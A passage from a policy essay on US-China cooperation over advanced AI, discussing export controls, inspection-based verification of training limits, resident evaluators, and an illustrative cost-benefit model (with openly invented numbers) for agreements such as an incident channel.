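New restrictions could also stop joint work before it starts. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, which China denied. An American laboratory is therefore unlikely to give Chinese testers generous access to a model. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said that normal exchanges could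 continue, but a cautious Chinese engineer might wait for a licence before explaining a safety method to a foreigner.

### Checks in place of trust

A limit on what both countries may build offers the largest direct benefit and demands the most from both. Governments that distrust each other could accept such a limit only with verification, which the November promise about military AI lacks.

A limit on training might require developers to declare every run above a certain size and to test the resulting model before release. Inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, how many advanced chips they hold and what those chips have been used for. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking how computing power is used are still at an early stage. Devices used for these checks would have to resist physical tampering, and spot checks on chip shipments could serve as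 a backup. Confirming a declaration is easier than investigating from nothing. For example, a developer could state which data it used to train a model, and a checker would only have to confirm or refute this.

Inspections deter cheating less well when training is faster. The government in the earlier example complies only if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret training run, they have a 27 per cent chance of finding one that lasts three months, which is just enough to deter the government. If better chips cut the run to two months, the chance falls to 19 per cent and the government would cheat. Negotiators would therefore have to keep strengthening the inspections as the technology improved.

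Inspectors can learn more than they came to check, such as which chips a building holds or how it is guarded. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a government helping to design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

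Resident evaluators would learn even more. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Dario Amodei's proposal would give outside evaluators the same access as employees while a developer trains its models. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to admit the other's citizens on those terms. Each might accept its own citizens as evaluators if they used a jointly designed test, but the other government would have to trust them unless it could check their results.

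Security services would gain a say in verification, because they would decide which buildings inspectors may enter. Verification would also help safety advocates, because a Chinese scientist could recommend an agreement without having to vouch for American compliance. Research on verification may therefore help the advocates more than foreign praise does, and rivals can begin it long before they agree on a limit.

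### Weighing the benefits against the costs

A rough calculation helps to show how much depends on the empowerment argument. Every number in it is invented.

Value = direct benefit + *p* × *q* × *B* − cost − *r* × *D*

In a hypothetical example, an agreement has a 30% chance of giving safety advocates in Beijing more influence and, if it does, a 20% chance that their influence changes policy. If a policy change is worth 100 units, the expected benefit from empowering them is 6. The agreement also has a cost of 3 and a 10% chance of causing a backlash against the advocates that does 40 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 4. The total is 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. If the agreement also has a direct benefit of 5, which it would achieve even if it strengthened nobody in Beijing, the total rises to +4.

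| Input | Assumed value | With no direct benefit, worthwhile if | With a direct benefit of 5, not worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, advocates gain influence | 0.3 | above 0.35 | below 0.10 |
| *q*, influence changes policy | 0.2 | above 0.23 | below 0.07 |
| *B*, benefit of the change | 100 | above 117 | below 33 |
| Cost | 3 | below 2 | above 7 |
| *r*, chance of backlash | 0.1 | below 0.075 | above 0.20 |
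| *D*, harm from backlash | 40 | below 30 | above 80 |

Without a direct benefit, a small change in any one input reverses the conclusion about whether a meeting is worthwhile. Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.35, so reasonable people could disagree about such a meeting indefinitely. With a direct benefit of 5, *p* would have to fall by two-thirds before the agreement stopped being worthwhile.

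Even with a direct benefit of 5, the agreement still depends on the disputed premise that foreigners can strengthen the advocates. If they can't, *p* is zero and the value is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2. To be worthwhile without that effect, the agreement would need a direct benefit of more than 7, the sum of its cost and the expected backlash. Negotiators can also reduce the backlash. If they treated the agreement as ordinary business between governments and never described any Chinese official as an ally, *r* might fall to 0.03. The value would then be 5 − 3 − 1.2 = +0.8 even with *p* at zero, so the agreement would be worth having whether or not it strengthened the advocates.

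An incident channel could plausibly meet this standard, because it needs few staff and might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Scientists' meetings bring little direct benefit, so their value depends almost entirely on *p* and *q*, but they cost so little that a small chance of success may justify them. A costly summit that produces only a declaration is the hardest to justify.

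The calculation leaves out the possibility that engagement strengthens the advocates' rivals. If that also had a 0.1 chance of happening, with equal and opposite effects on policy, the empowerment term would fall from 6 to 4, and the totals would be −3 and +2.

### The price of legitimacy and time

Critics would reply that the assumed cost is far too low. They would say that any forum lets Beijing present itself as responsible whatever its laboratories do, and takes up months of officials' time while the models keep improving. If this raised the cost from 3 to 8, the agreement with a direct benefit of 5 would be worth −1. Some American officials have a related worry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident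 channel*).

The five forms differ a good deal in how much legitimacy they would give Beijing. A summit gives it photographs and a signed text to display, whereas a test message between two technical offices gives it very little. Kratsios's worry also applies more to a United Nations body than to a telephone line between two capitals. The critics' objection is stronger for a bilateral dialogue, since Chinese leaders can present it as proof that Washington treats them as equals.

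The argument about time is strongest when officials use talks as a reason to put off rules at home. But refusing to talk doesn't guarantee that they will write those rules. Official AI talks stopped for two years after Geneva, and Congress still passed no law requiring developers to report incidents. For the incident channel, at least, the domestic and diplomatic work largely overlap, because neither government can operate the channel without a domestic reporting system, which it ought to want anyway.

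A failed forum can also stay open because closing it would look like a diplomatic insult. To avoid this, the two governments could agree at the start that the channel will lapse after two years unless both renew it. They could also set conditions for renewal, such as regular test messages and a reporting duty in each country. An American official who thought the channel useless could then let it expire without a public quarrel, and a Chinese advocate who wanted to keep it could point the ministries to the deadline.
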